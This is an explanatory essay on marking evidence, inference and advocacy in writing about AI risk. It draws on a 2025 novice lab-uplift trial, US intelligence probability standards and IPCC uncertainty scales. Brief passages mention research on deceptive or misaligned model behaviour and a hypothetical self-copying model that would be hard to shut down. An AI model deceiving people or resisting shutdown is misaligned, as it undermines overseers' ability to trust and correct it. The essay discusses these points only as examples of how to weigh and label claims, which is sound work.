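# Separating evidence, inference and advocacy in writing about AI risk

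## What does it mean to separate evidence, inference and advocacy?

Writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) report observations, draw conclusions from them and urge people to act, often in the same paragraph. These are different kinds of claim. *Evidence* is what someone observed or measured, and the conditions under which they did so. An *inference* is a conclusion that goes beyond the observations and depends on assumptions. *Advocacy* is a claim about what someone should do, and it depends on values as well as facts.

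Separating evidence, inference and advocacy means showing readers which claims are which. A reader who doubts a piece of evidence can ask for the records or repeat the measurement, and one who doubts an inference can examine its assumptions. Two people can agree on every fact and still disagree about what a text advocates. The separation matters most when a text informs a decision. For example, AI developers sometimes present a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. If an assumption in that argument is mistaken for a measurement, the conclusion looks better supported than it is. Intelligence analysts and climate scientists face the same problem and have their own ways of marking claims.

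### One trial, three kinds of claim

Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, began to outscore specialists on written biology tests in 2025. OpenAI's o3 model beat 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. These scores don't show whether an untrained person could use a model to make a virus in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial designed to find out.

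Researchers recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks in an equipped laboratory in Massachusetts. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, without the usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet. Nobody taught either group the methods. The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a relatively safe virus. The scientists who assessed the samples did not know which group they came from.

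Four of the 77 people with AI models finished all three tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). If the models made no difference, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to them about three times in four (P = 0.759). These figures are evidence, and so are the results that lean in the models' favour. The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks, including cell culture (68.8% against 55.3%), and more of its members got through 21 of the 22 intermediate steps.

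The headline finding of no significant difference does not show that the models had no effect. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two completion rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with the models cutting novices' success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it. So few people finished that, by Hong and colleagues' own calculation, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

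Nobody in the trial used the models of late 2026, so a writer who claims that those models give novices no help either has to assume that the result reflects a true absence of help and that newer models share the limits of the old ones. Both assumptions are doubtful. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) examined the participants' conversations with the models and found several consequential mistakes that 2026 models no longer make. Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, presents the result as a "snapshot" of mid-2025 in its summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, and calls for regular repeats.

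The opposite claim, that current models help novices a great deal in the laboratory, is also an inference. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, describes a small trial in which novices wrote plans for reconstructing a virus, but nobody tested the plans. A single participant earned about 85% of the comparison group's combined score. Reflection's laboratory trials of more capable models are still at an early stage.

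People can also draw different inferences from the same evidence. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked biosecurity experts, virologists and people with a record of accurate forecasts how likely a very large human-caused disease outbreak was in 2028. Of the 65 who answered again after learning the trial's result, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 didn't change it and 9 raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

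Arguing that developers should loosen or keep their safeguards is advocacy. Someone who thinks the models are useless to attackers may still want safeguards as a precaution with few downsides, while someone who thinks the models help a little may want looser ones because filters also block honest researchers. One of the trial's co-authors kept policy advice separate from the study by publishing it in a METR post, which opens with a note that these are personal takeaways and that readers should consider the study first. The co-author advises building safeguards before any trial shows an urgent need for them, arguing that they take months to develop. The trial did not measure development time, and the co-author does not claim that it did.

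Hong and colleagues are less careful on this point near the end of their discussion, where they write that "this study demonstrates that effective biosecurity policy cannot be a static determination". This is a sensible recommendation, but they word it as a finding, and a comparison of completion rates cannot demonstrate it.

### The same argument, unmarked and marked

Here is an invented passage of a familiar type, with the three kinds of claim run together:

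> A rigorous trial has shown that AI gives novices no real help in the laboratory. A lack of hands-on skill stops amateurs. No chatbot can supply that skill, and today's models are no different. Developers should stop blocking the biology questions that honest researchers need answered.

The date of the trial has gone, "no significant difference" has become "no real help", and a guess about why the novices failed stands beside the result as though someone had measured it. The same writer could make the same case like this (the probability is as invented as the passage):

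An argument that AI developers should loosen their filters on biology questions can be separated into its parts. The *observation* is that in a randomised trial in mid-2025, 4 of 77 novices with AI models completed three core laboratory tasks, compared with 5 of 76 with the internet alone. The difference was not statistically significant, and the trial was too small to rule out a doubling of the success rate. The *assumption* is that the novices failed mainly because they lacked hands-on skill, not because the models advised them badly. The *judgement* is that late-2026 models probably give novices little help either (60% likely, with low confidence because the trial did not include them). The *recommendation* is that developers should loosen their filters, which puts the needs of honest researchers above a possible increase in misuse. The assumption is the *crux*, because if bad advice caused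 most of the failures, better models would remove that obstacle and undermine both the judgement and the recommendation.

The writer still wants the same thing, but a reader can now see that a proposal with possibly grave consequences depends on a 60% judgement.

The words in italics, apart from the last, are *claim-type labels*, which mark a statement as an observation, a judgement, an assumption or a recommendation. A related device, the *evidence level*, grades a study by the kind of conclusion its design can support. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose three levels for research on human-like misbehaviour in AI models, such as deception. One covers what a model does, another the effects of that behaviour, and the third why it happens.

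A *confidence tag* is a word or number that shows how sure the writer is of a claim, such as "60% likely; low confidence". In a guide to "reasoning transparency" for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, Luke Muehlhauser recommends adding such tags to major claims, along with a note of what supports them. The note can be as short as "Supposedly (I haven't checked)", one of the guide's examples. This phrase would rarely appear in a scientific paper, but it helps readers judge how much weight to put on the claim. Some essayists begin a text with a general note, called an *epistemic status*, on how sure they are and what the text is based on.

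A *crux* is a question whose answer would change a person's view on the larger dispute. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, use the word for a common objection in the argument over AI and biological weapons: how can AI help someone who lacks tacit knowledge, the know-how that people acquire by practice and find hard to write down? They answer that basic laboratory skills take weeks or months to learn, and that only expert judgement takes years. Stating a crux fully means specifying both the question and which answer would change whose view, so that other people know what to investigate.

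Rodriguez and colleagues investigated something close to the crux in the marked passage. For the DNA task, participants first had to pick the right pieces from a set of 17, which takes no manual skill. Of the 60 people with AI models who requested materials, the original analysis counted 56 as having asked for the right ones, but many of them had asked for other pieces as well. When the researchers checked the notebooks for what people used in their last attempt, only 29 had a combination and a method that could have worked. Twelve succeeded, so the success rate at the bench may have been as high as 41% among those 29. This weakens the assumption that poor manual skill was the main obstacle, but does not refute it, since the people who chose correctly may also have been more able, and the others might have failed at the bench anyway.

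### Likelihood and analytic confidence

The tag in the marked passage has two parts. *Likelihood* is the probability that an event happens or a statement is true. *Analytic confidence* is how solid the basis for that judgement is.

A sensible person would put the chance of heads on the next toss at 50% both for a coin known to be fair and for an untested coin that may favour either side. The likelihood is the same, but analytic confidence is high for the fair coin and very low for the untested one.

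The difference shows when new evidence arrives. Suppose each coin lands heads ten times running. For the coin you know to be fair, the chance of heads on the next toss is still 50%. For the untested coin, if you began by treating every possible bias as equally credible, the chance of heads after *h* heads in *n* tosses is (*h* + 1)/(*n* + 2), which is 1/2 before the first toss and 11/12, or about 92%, after ten heads. Low analytic confidence means that a little new information could change the estimate a lot. This makes no difference to a bet on the next toss, but it matters a good deal to someone choosing between acting now and testing first.

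Some philosophers think a single number is the wrong way to describe belief about the untested coin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* describes an alternative, which represents a person's belief as a set of probabilities, like the opinions of a committee. Every member would answer 50% for the fair coin, but their answers for the untested coin might range from near 0% to near 100%.

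Ordinary prose can distinguish how likely something is from how robust that estimate is. Muehlhauser cites a statement that the chance of transformative AI within 20 years was "at least 10% with moderate robustness, and at least 1% with high robustness". Readers learn both the estimate and how far it might fall under scrutiny, which they could not tell apart if the writer had said only "fairly confident".

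### Four ways a label can succeed

Suppose a writer states in a report that a repeat of the trial with late-2026 models would "probably" show a higher completion rate with AI than without, and means a 70% chance. Whether "probably" is an adequate label depends on its purpose.

*Interpretation accuracy* is whether readers take a label to mean what its writer intended or its official scale specifies. A reader who takes "probably" to mean 95% has misread it, and printing the intended number would help.

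*Reader calibration* is whether readers end up about as sure of a claim as the evidence warrants. A reader can understand that the writer gives a claim a 70% probability and still come away certain of it, because the writer is famous or the scenario is frightening. And if the evidence supports less than 70%, a reader who adopts the writer's figure is overconfident too.

*Writer calibration* is how closely a writer's stated probabilities match how often the claims prove true. About seven in ten of the claims a writer tags at 70% should turn out right. One claim can't show whether a writer is well calibrated, so forecasting researchers use formulas called scoring rules to grade many predictions at once. A forecast can be perfectly clear and still badly mislead anyone who plans around it. In the survey by Parry and colleagues, the virologists' median forecast for the group with AI models was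 a 40% completion rate, but the actual rate was 5.2%.

*Policy uptake* is the use of research by officials or legislators, from reading and citing it to changing a decision because of it. It can be independent of everything above. For example, a minister may ignore a carefully tagged report and act on a newspaper column with no tags.

Success on one of these measures is therefore weak evidence about the others. A survey in which readers correctly interpret "likely" gives no information about whether the claims marked "likely" come true.

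### Why the boundaries are hard to draw

Even observations depend on researchers' decisions. Across all 153 participants, the AI group's advantage in cell culture just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among the 128 who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the advantage was significant (79.7% against 62.5%, P = 0.025). The two analyses used the same data and differed only in which participants they included. Hong and colleagues also changed a rule on the second day because so few people had met the original standard for measuring liquids. They let people with up to twice the permitted error move on to later tasks. In the DNA task, the counts of 56 and 29 come from applying different definitions of a correct choice to the same participants.

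The choice of task matters even more. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to LLMs raised novices' accuracy on computer-based tests from about 5% to over 17%. Both "AI helps novices with biology" and "AI does not significantly help novices with biology" can look like observations if the writer doesn't say what the novices were doing.

Research on the behaviour of AI models has the same difficulty. Gupta and colleagues scored one set of model outputs repeatedly, changing which AI model acted as judge and how they treated borderline scores. The share of "misaligned" answers, roughly those that conflict with what the developers intended, ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. Where to set the threshold for calling an answer misaligned depends partly on whether one would rather miss a danger or raise a false alarm. This is one reason some philosophers hold that values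 enter scientific judgement itself.

The labels are still useful, but a writer who calls something an observation should give the date, the participants, the task and the rule for counting. Inference and advocacy are hard to keep separate for a different reason. A writer who fears a catastrophe has a motive to overstate the evidence for it. Gupta and colleagues accept that weak evidence can justify precautions such as monitoring and incident reporting when the possible harm is severe, but they object to describing that evidence as settled in order to get the precautions adopted.

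## How do intelligence agencies mark judgements?

Intelligence analysts write about things that other governments are trying to hide, so much of what they report is inference, and officials may act on it quickly. The United States has published detailed rules for marking those inferences. The rules draw heavily on lessons from two estimates, one from 1951 that its own authors understood in different ways and one from 2002 that was badly wrong.

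### A "serious possibility"

Sherman Kent, a historian who helped establish analysis as a profession at the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), opens his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability* with an officer describing aerial photographs. The officer says that one place has a new airfield with a 10,000-foot runway, that it is "almost certainly" a military airfield, and that its owners could turn it into a strategic base and sooner or later "probably will".

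The runway is about as close to plain fact as intelligence gets, because the camera recorded it. The military purpose is an inference from strong but circumstantial evidence, such as the presence of only military aircraft, and Kent puts its probability at about 90%. The prediction has almost no evidence behind it, and no spy could supply any if the owners haven't decided. Claims about AI risk divide in much the same way. Testing may show whether a model can plan a cyberattack, but not whether the developer will release it next year if the developer hasn't decided.

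National Intelligence Estimates are the agencies' joint assessments of major questions. One issued in March 1951 concluded that an attack on Yugoslavia that year by the Soviet Union or its allies "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later, the head of the State Department's policy planning staff asked Kent what odds the phrase meant. Kent had in mind about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official was startled, because he had taken it to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other members of the board that had approved the wording, and their answers ranged from about 20% to about 80%.

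An earlier draft, the CIA's *NIE-29* (13 February 1951), was no clearer. It states that the possibility of an attack "cannot be overlooked", which fits almost any probability above zero.

Kent recalled this informal poll more than a decade later, so it is anecdotal evidence. But it prompted him and a colleague, Max Foster, to look for a fixed vocabulary. They first attached odds to 11 phrases, but realised that these distinctions were finer than their evidence could support. Their second attempt began with the numbers and had five bands: "almost certain" (93%, give or take about 6), "probable" (75%, give or take 12), "chances about even" (50%, give or take 10), "probably not" (30%, give or take 10) and "almost certainly not" (7%, give or take 5). They kept "possible" for things that might happen but whose odds nobody could estimate, and banned adjectives in front of it, which ruled out "serious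 possibility".

Kent noticed a weakness in the lower half of the chart. "Unlikely" is the correct word for a grave event with a 30% chance of happening, but it sounds more dismissive than the writer intends. This matters for AI risk, where many arguments are about outcomes that the writer thinks are improbable but disastrous.

Some colleagues, whom Kent called the "poets", objected that the chart gave language a bogus precision and pointed out that many readers would miss the intended meanings. A CIA note introducing Kent's essay records that the effort to quantify judgements "did not prevail". Kesselman (2008), in *Verbal probability expressions in national intelligence estimates*, examined the key judgements of estimates from the 1950s to the 2000s and found that the term analysts used most was "will", which appeared over 700 times. That count doesn't show how often they softened it, as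 in "will probably".

### Confidence without a definition

Kent's chart covers likelihood, not analytic confidence. The National Intelligence University, part of the US intelligence community, traced the history of confidence levels in a review that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) released in 2024. For decades agencies used them only occasionally. In 1976 the Defense Intelligence Agency tried giving each judgement a percentage for its probability and a letter for the analyst's confidence in the sources, but soon dropped the scheme. By the early 2000s estimates increasingly included confidence levels, but agencies had no criteria for assigning them.

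The October 2002 US intelligence estimate on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction sorted selected conclusions under high, moderate and low confidence. It expressed high confidence that Iraq was continuing its chemical, biological, nuclear and missile programmes, and expanding some of them. It expressed moderate confidence that Iraq had no nuclear weapon but was "likely" to have one by 2007 to 2009. The estimate did not define these terms, so readers could not tell what evidence was required for high confidence, or how to combine "moderate" with "likely". After the 2003 invasion, searchers found no stockpiles of the weapons. Definitions alone would not have corrected the judgements, but they might have forced the drafters to explain how little evidence supported them.

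Congress responded to the Iraq estimate and the attacks of 11 September 2001 with the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004. The act requires evaluators to check whether analysts "properly caveat and express uncertainties or confidence in analytic judgments". In 2007 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) implemented this requirement through Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), instructing analysts to state and explain their level of confidence.

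The 2007 directive did not define the confidence levels. According to the university's review, most agencies settled on high, moderate and low but disagreed about the criteria. All stressed the quality of the sources, while some also considered the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the chance that an adversary was deceiving them. Different agencies could therefore assign different levels to the same evidence. Senior readers complained, and in 2013 a deputy director, Robert Cardillo, issued guidance that distinguished the probability of an event from confidence in the judgement. A new version of ICD 203 adopted the distinction in 2015.

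### What ICD 203 requires

The 2015 version of ODNI's *Analytic Standards* contains nine standards of analytic "tradecraft", three of which do the most to separate evidence from inference.

The standard on source quality requires analysts to identify the sources and methods behind their judgements and describe what affects their credibility, including the age of the information, whether the source had direct access to it, and the source's motives and possible bias. ODNI also encourages analysts to summarise the strengths and weaknesses of the sources as a whole and say which ones matter most to the key judgements. A long list of citations doesn't give readers this assessment, and twenty references in a paper on AI risk may all lead back to one experiment.

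The standard on uncertainty requires analysts to state how likely an event is, how confident they are in the basis for that judgement, and what makes them unsure. They must describe likelihood with one of two sets of terms. The table shows both, separated by semicolons, beside the probability yardstick that the UK's Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment publishes.

| ICD 203 terms | ICD 203 band | UK term | UK band |
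|---|---|---|---|
| almost no chance; remote | 1–5% | remote chance | 0–5% |
| very unlikely; highly improbable | 5–20% | highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| unlikely; improbable | 20–45% | unlikely | 25–35% |
| roughly even chance; roughly even odds | 45–55% | realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| likely; probable | 55–80% | likely; probable | 55–75% |
| very likely; highly probable | 80–95% | highly likely | 80–90% |
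| almost certain; nearly certain | 95–99% | almost certain | 95–100% |

The British probability bands have gaps between them, unlike the American ones. A 42% chance is "unlikely" on the American scale and a "realistic possibility" on the British one, a phrase that also breaks Kent's rule against adjectives. A writer who borrows these words for a report on AI has to say which scale they come from. Even then, readers may interpret the words differently from how the scale defines them, a possibility that experimenters have tested.

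ICD 203 also forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. "We have low confidence that an attack is likely" could mean that the chance is 55–80% but the evidence is thin, or that an attack probably isn't coming. Using two sentences removes the ambiguity: "An attack is likely. We have low confidence in this judgement because it rests on one source." The earlier example about AI and laboratory novices, tagged "60% likely, with low confidence", would break the rule, although the number makes it harder to misread.

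Kent had noticed a similar problem with the phrase "we believe it likely". If "we believe" and "likely" each mean 75%, a literal reader would multiply them and get about 56%, which the writer almost never intends.

The standard on distinguishing information from judgements comes closest to separating evidence from inference. ODNI defines *assumptions* as "suppositions used to frame or support an argument" and *judgements* as conclusions that draw on information, analysis and assumptions. Analysts must state an assumption when an argument hinges on it or when it fills an important gap in the information. They should also explain how the judgement would be affected if the assumption were wrong and, where appropriate, what new evidence would change their minds.

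A single word can turn an observation into a judgement. *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (McMahon, 2024) gives the example of a surveillance team watching a suspected spy, who drives through stop lights, goes the wrong way down a one-way street and pulls over. Those are observations, but "the suspect drove evasively" is a judgement, because it attributes a purpose to the driving. It is easy to make the same mistake when describing AI systems. "The model gave a false answer" can be an observation, but "the model lied" adds a claim about why it did so.

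ICD 203 keeps advocacy out of assessments by forbidding analysts to shape them to suit a policy. ODNI's *Objectivity* explains that the intelligence agencies do "not make policy recommendations". They can follow this rule because other officials decide what to do. The rule suits AI risk less well, because the same organisation often does the research and campaigns on it.

### Rewriting a short report

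Here is an invented report that breaks most of these rules:

> Norland is building an AI computing centre at Port Vale to develop cyberweapons. We have moderate confidence that it will probably open by July. The United States should block further chip exports to Norland.

Suppose the analysts have satellite images and a conversation with an engineer. The first change is to describe both sources and their weaknesses, because the original contains nothing about how anyone knows these things.

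The next phrase, "to develop cyberweapons", reads as a fact, but neither source reported it. The engineer said only that the army's cyber unit had reserved space. The purpose is therefore a judgement, and it should be stated with the assumption that connects it to the evidence.

The second sentence mixes confidence with likelihood, so it has to be split in two. Giving each judgement its own confidence level also shows that the evidence is better for the opening date than for the purpose, which was unclear in the original. The analysts use "likely" throughout because ICD 203 discourages mixing its two sets of likelihood terms and requires a disclaimer from anyone who does.

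Finally, the call for an export ban has to go. The analysts can still explain what a ban would do, because another of the nine standards asks them to address the implications of their findings. The result looks like this:

> Satellite images from 3 May show six finished halls at Port Vale and a power substation under construction. An engineer on the project, whose earlier reports proved accurate, told us he had heard from a colleague that the army's cyber unit has reserved half the centre. The centre will likely open by July. We have moderate confidence in this judgement, because the images are recent but do not show whether the chips have arrived. The army will likely use the centre to develop cyberweapons. We have low confidence in this judgement, because it rests on one second-hand report. We also assume the unit wants the computers for attack. If it wants them for defence, the judgement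 is wrong. We would be more confident if the army recruited specialists in breaking into foreign networks. Norland makes no advanced chips, so a halt in chip exports to it would likely delay the opening.

The new version is more than four times as long, and a busy official might prefer the old one. But the new one shows that the most alarming claim depends on a remark by the engineer's colleague, so the official can ask for better evidence before acting on it.

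### The trouble with confidence levels

The confidence levels in the rewritten report, "moderate" and "low", are still vague. ICD 203 attaches percentages to its likelihood terms but doesn't define the confidence levels. It mentions only what confidence may depend on, such as the logic of the argument, the quantity and quality of the sources and the analysts' understanding of the topic.

The university's reviewers concluded that the 2015 changes had not ended the confusion. They wrote that most reports appeared to default to "moderate", and a label that rarely varies gives readers little information. They worked from official guidance, internal discussions and reader feedback up to April 2019. They did not publish a count of confidence levels, so the default to "moderate" is their impression, and practice may have changed since.

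They also argue that likelihood and confidence are hard to separate, because the same factors determine both. In their example, it makes sense to write with moderate confidence that Sylvania "probably" will invade Freedonia tomorrow, but it is nonsense to write that it "almost certainly" will and then admit to low confidence.

The untested coin described earlier shows why. An estimate of 50% is compatible with very low confidence, but raising it to 95% takes 18 heads in 18 tosses, which is no longer thin evidence. So a stated confidence level adds the most information when the likelihood is in the middle of the scale. Near either end, low confidence suggests that the probability is too extreme.

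The reviewers set out four options for confidence levels: write better guidance, rebuild the concept, replace it or do nothing. They thought it was time to consider refining or replacing the levels, and asked their readers which course to take. For writers on AI risk, the easiest remedy is to give the reason along with the level, as the rewritten report does. Even a reader who has never seen a definition of "low" can learn something from "Low confidence, because it rests on one second-hand report".

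### Analysis written with AI

ICD 203 does not mention AI. Amendments since 2015 concern annual training and an ombudsman for analysts' complaints, and public lists of the directives show no revision to it from 2025 or 2026. That evidence is incomplete, because the Federation of American Scientists' list includes 2025 amendments to other directives but omits the 2022 amendment to ICD 203. ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives*, an archived web page, carries a notice that the policies are "under review".

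In December 2024 ODNI issued a standard for citing public and commercial information that also covers generative AI tools, according to MeriTalk's *ODNI unveils new open source data AI services guidelines*. ODNI's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* refers to ICD 203 on analytic bias. Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies’ AI adoption* (2026) reports that by March 2026 the office was developing another framework to speed up the agencies' use of AI.

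ICD 203 divides a report into information from sources and the assumptions and judgements of analysts. If an AI model summarises a surveillance team's notes as "the suspect drove evasively", the summary contains an inference that no analyst made. An analyst who treats the summary as source material then passes that inference on as evidence.

In *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, Lillis and Cohen (2026) describe a report that circulated in the US military that spring, during the war with Iran. It wrongly claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and the military began planning a response. They rely on unnamed sources.

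McMahon, a US government analyst, proposes that AI tools should cite and quote their sources and separate facts from descriptions that interpret them. A new passage in ICD 203 would require analysts to rely on their own judgement and be able to explain it. McMahon also considers asking them to disclose any use of AI, but notes that they may not know when software has already sorted or filtered their material.

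Pfaff (2026), in *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, would go further and require analysts to mark which contributions came from AI and describe the prompts they used. Analysts could easily label a paragraph that a model drafted. But Pfaff worries most that a model can shape how analysts frame a question before they have written anything, and that influence would be much harder to label.

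## How does the IPCC mark confidence and likelihood?

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is a United Nations body with 195 member governments. Hundreds of volunteer scientists assess what existing research on climate change supports, but the IPCC does no research of its own. It aims to inform policy without prescribing it. Three working groups each write a volume: one on physical science, one on the effects of climate change, and one on reducing emissions. Each volume has long chapters and a short Summary for Policymakers, which governments approve line by line.

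IPCC authors often have hundreds of studies to draw on, which may conflict, while intelligence analysts may have only two or three sources for a judgement. The IPCC's labels therefore reflect how far the sources agree, as well as how good they are. Writers on AI risk also work mostly from published research, so in this respect the IPCC is a closer model for them than intelligence analysis.

### From evidence to label

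The *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out the current rules. The Sixth Assessment, published from 2021, also used them.

Authors start by rating the evidence for a finding as *limited*, *medium* or *robust*, considering its type, amount, quality and consistency. They rate agreement separately, as *low*, *medium* or *high*. Evidence is usually most robust when several independent lines of good research support the same finding.

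Authors then combine the two ratings into one of five confidence levels: *very low*, *low*, *medium*, *high* or *very high*. More evidence and more agreement should go with higher confidence, but there is no formula, so two teams can give different levels to the same pair of ratings. If evidence is limited and agreement is low, authors should report those two ratings without assigning a confidence level. They should present findings with *low* or *very low* confidence only on matters of major concern, and explain why they are including them.

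Authors use a likelihood term only when they can quantify the probability from statistics, models or a structured survey of experts. The full scale has ten terms, including three optional ones from the Fourth Assessment (marked with an asterisk).

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| virtually certain | 99–100% |
| extremely likely* | 95–100% |
| very likely | 90–100% |
| likely | 66–100% |
| more likely than not* | above 50% |
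| about as likely as not | 33–66% |
| unlikely | 0–33% |
| very unlikely | 0–10% |
| extremely unlikely* | 0–5% |
| exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

These bands overlap, unlike those on the American intelligence scale, so an event with a 97% chance is "likely", "very likely" and "extremely likely" at once. The same words also mean different things on the two scales. A US analyst would call an 85% chance "very likely", while an IPCC author would call it "likely".

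Mastrandrea and colleagues forbid authors to use "about as likely as not" when they don't know. For the untested coin described earlier, an IPCC author would report limited evidence, not a 50% chance.

Authors should be as precise as their knowledge allows. If they know only the direction of a change, or its rough size, they give a confidence level. If they can estimate a range, they add its likelihood where possible. If they can estimate a whole probability distribution, they should show it. They can state overwhelmingly supported findings as facts, with no label.

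Groups tend to converge on one view and become overconfident in it, so Mastrandrea and colleagues suggest that each author write down an estimate before the discussion starts. This could have helped Kent's board in 1951, before it approved "serious possibility". Mastrandrea and colleagues also advise authors to rate a cause separately from its effect. For example, a writer on AI risk might be very sure that a model able to copy itself would be hard to shut down, but unsure whether any model will be able to copy itself.

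Finally, authors must write a *traceable account*, a passage in the chapter that explains how they got from the evidence to the label, so that a reader who doubts a "medium confidence" can check their reasoning.

### How much will the world warm?

Equilibrium climate sensitivity is how much the planet would eventually warm if carbon dioxide in the air doubled from its pre-industrial level. In *The IPCC Uncertainty Framework*, Harris describes how the Sixth Assessment estimated it.

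The estimate draws on several lines of evidence, including the physics of climate processes, modern temperature records and traces of ancient climates. Each has its own weakness. Modern records cover a short period, and scientists are unsure how much warming airborne particles have offset. Reconstructions of ancient climates are uncertain about both the temperatures and their causes. Because the weaknesses differ, agreement between the lines is stronger evidence than it would be if they shared the same weakness. If two independent lines each make a value below 2°C improbable, together they make it even less probable.

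This evidence was good enough for the IPCC to put numbers on the answer, so it could use likelihood terms. Its best estimate was 3°C. It judged the true value "likely" to lie between 2.5 and 4°C, meaning a probability of at least 66%, and "very likely" to lie between 2 and 5°C, meaning at least 90%. That leaves a probability of up to 10% that the value is below 2°C or above 5°C, and the terms don't show how that probability is split between the two.

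The IPCC also had only medium confidence in the upper end of the "very likely" range. This matters for worst-case planning because the estimate is weakest for the levels of warming that would do the most harm.

The guidance is unclear about whether authors may pair a likelihood with a confidence level below high. Mastrandrea and colleagues let authors omit the confidence level beside a likelihood if it is high or very high, which implies that authors may state a lower level. Elsewhere, they write that confidence should be high or very high when authors assign a likelihood.

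### What authors do with the scales

In its Fifth Assessment, the IPCC wrote that 1983–2012 was "likely" the warmest 30-year period of the last 1,400 years in the Northern Hemisphere, with "medium confidence". IPCC authors disagree about what such a pair of labels means. *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports* (Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues, 2022) cites interviews in which some authors treated confidence and likelihood as interchangeable. Others thought that the likelihood comes from a model or statistical analysis, while the confidence level is the authors' judgement of that analysis. Several interviewees blamed inconsistent labelling on lack of time, and some teams added the labels only after they had written the text.

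Kause and colleagues also surveyed authors working on the Sixth Assessment and its special reports. Among physical scientists, 81% said they always or very frequently followed the guidance on confidence, compared with 53% of social scientists and 50% of engineers. Only 16 physical scientists answered, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but a gap would make sense. One respondent complained of being "shoehorned" into language poorly suited to human choices and values. Much writing on AI risk is about what companies and governments will do, so it would run into the same difficulty.

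The survey also tested whether authors knew what their own terms meant. When asked what range of probabilities matched "likely" with high confidence, half gave a range within the official 66–100%. Only 18% did so for "likely" with medium confidence. For "very unlikely", the figures were 42% with high confidence and 20% with medium. Answers were closer to 50% when the stated confidence was lower, which suggests that respondents were adjusting the probability to reflect their doubts about the evidence. Mastrandrea and colleagues rule out this practice, although asking for one range to represent two labels tends to encourage it. Budescu and others have asked the public similar questions.

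The IPCC guidance requires assessors to give no confidence level to a finding with low evidence and low agreement. When Kause and colleagues described such a finding, only 12% of respondents declined to give it one.

The labels also change between the chapters and the summary for policymakers. In the chapters of the IPCC's 2019 special report on the oceans and ice, authors often rated evidence and agreement separately. In the summary, 98.5% of the uncertainty terms were confidence levels, and "low confidence" had nearly disappeared. A single confidence level doesn't show why the authors are unsure. "Medium confidence" can mean that there are few studies or that many studies conflict, and the difference matters to a reader deciding whether to fund more research.

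### Why the average label is "medium"

Herrando-Pérez, Bradshaw and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Language Backs Conservatism in Climate-Change Assessments*, counted 3,191 labels in the Fifth Assessment's volume on physical science. They scored confidence from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high). The average in the Summary for Policymakers was 3.3, close to "medium", and the chapters' average was similar. The average likelihood label was "likely" or its counterpart, "unlikely". The researchers call this tone "remarkably conservative", given how strongly scientists agree that people are changing the climate.

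The average confidence label is a poor guide to how sure the IPCC is of its main conclusions, partly because the most certain ones have no label to count. In its summary, the IPCC states as a fact that the climate system has been taking up energy. It then rates how well scientists understand ten influences on that change, and six get low or medium confidence. Someone who averaged those labels would conclude that the IPCC was unsure whether the climate system has been taking up energy. Herrando-Pérez and colleagues recognise the problem and suggest giving established facts their own top label.

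Authors can also choose which range to report. A "likely" range is narrower than a "very likely" range for the same quantity, so frequent use of "likely" in a volume may only reflect its authors' preference for narrow ranges.

Still, Herrando-Pérez and colleagues think some of the caution is defensive, and there are reasons for it. The Fourth Assessment called it "very likely" that the Himalayan glaciers would melt completely by 2035, a date about three centuries too early. Opponents of climate policy search the reports for such mistakes, and one bad claim can discredit thousands of sound ones. Consistency also helps, and O'Reilly (2022), in *Uncertainty*, credits the shared vocabulary with encouraging trust and making statistical findings easier to compare with qualitative ones.

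This defence is plausible, but counting labels doesn't test it. The scale also didn't prevent the glacier error, where the report attached a strong label to a false claim. Caution can mislead too. O'Reilly describes how the Fourth Assessment left out the rapid flow of ice sheets, with a note saying so. A town that built its sea defences for the middle of the projected range could end up with walls that are too low. Writers on AI risk face the same choice between risking false alarms and risking understatement, and a reputation for never raising a false alarm has little value if it comes from leaving out the disasters that are hardest to quantify.

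### Bargaining over the labels

Governments approved the physical science summary of the Sixth Assessment at an online meeting in July and August 2021. O'Reilly uses published records of the meeting to show how delegates argued over the labels.

Saudi Arabia objected to the word "unequivocally" in the statement about human influence on warming. India added that confidence in that influence differed between the atmosphere, the ocean and the land. Valérie Masson-Delmotte, who co-chaired the working group, replied that the sentence was a statement of fact, and the authors agreed. The word stayed, but the delegates compromised by naming the atmosphere, ocean and land instead of the "climate system". In another passage, Saudi Arabia opposed the word "dominant" because it was not one of the IPCC's calibrated terms.

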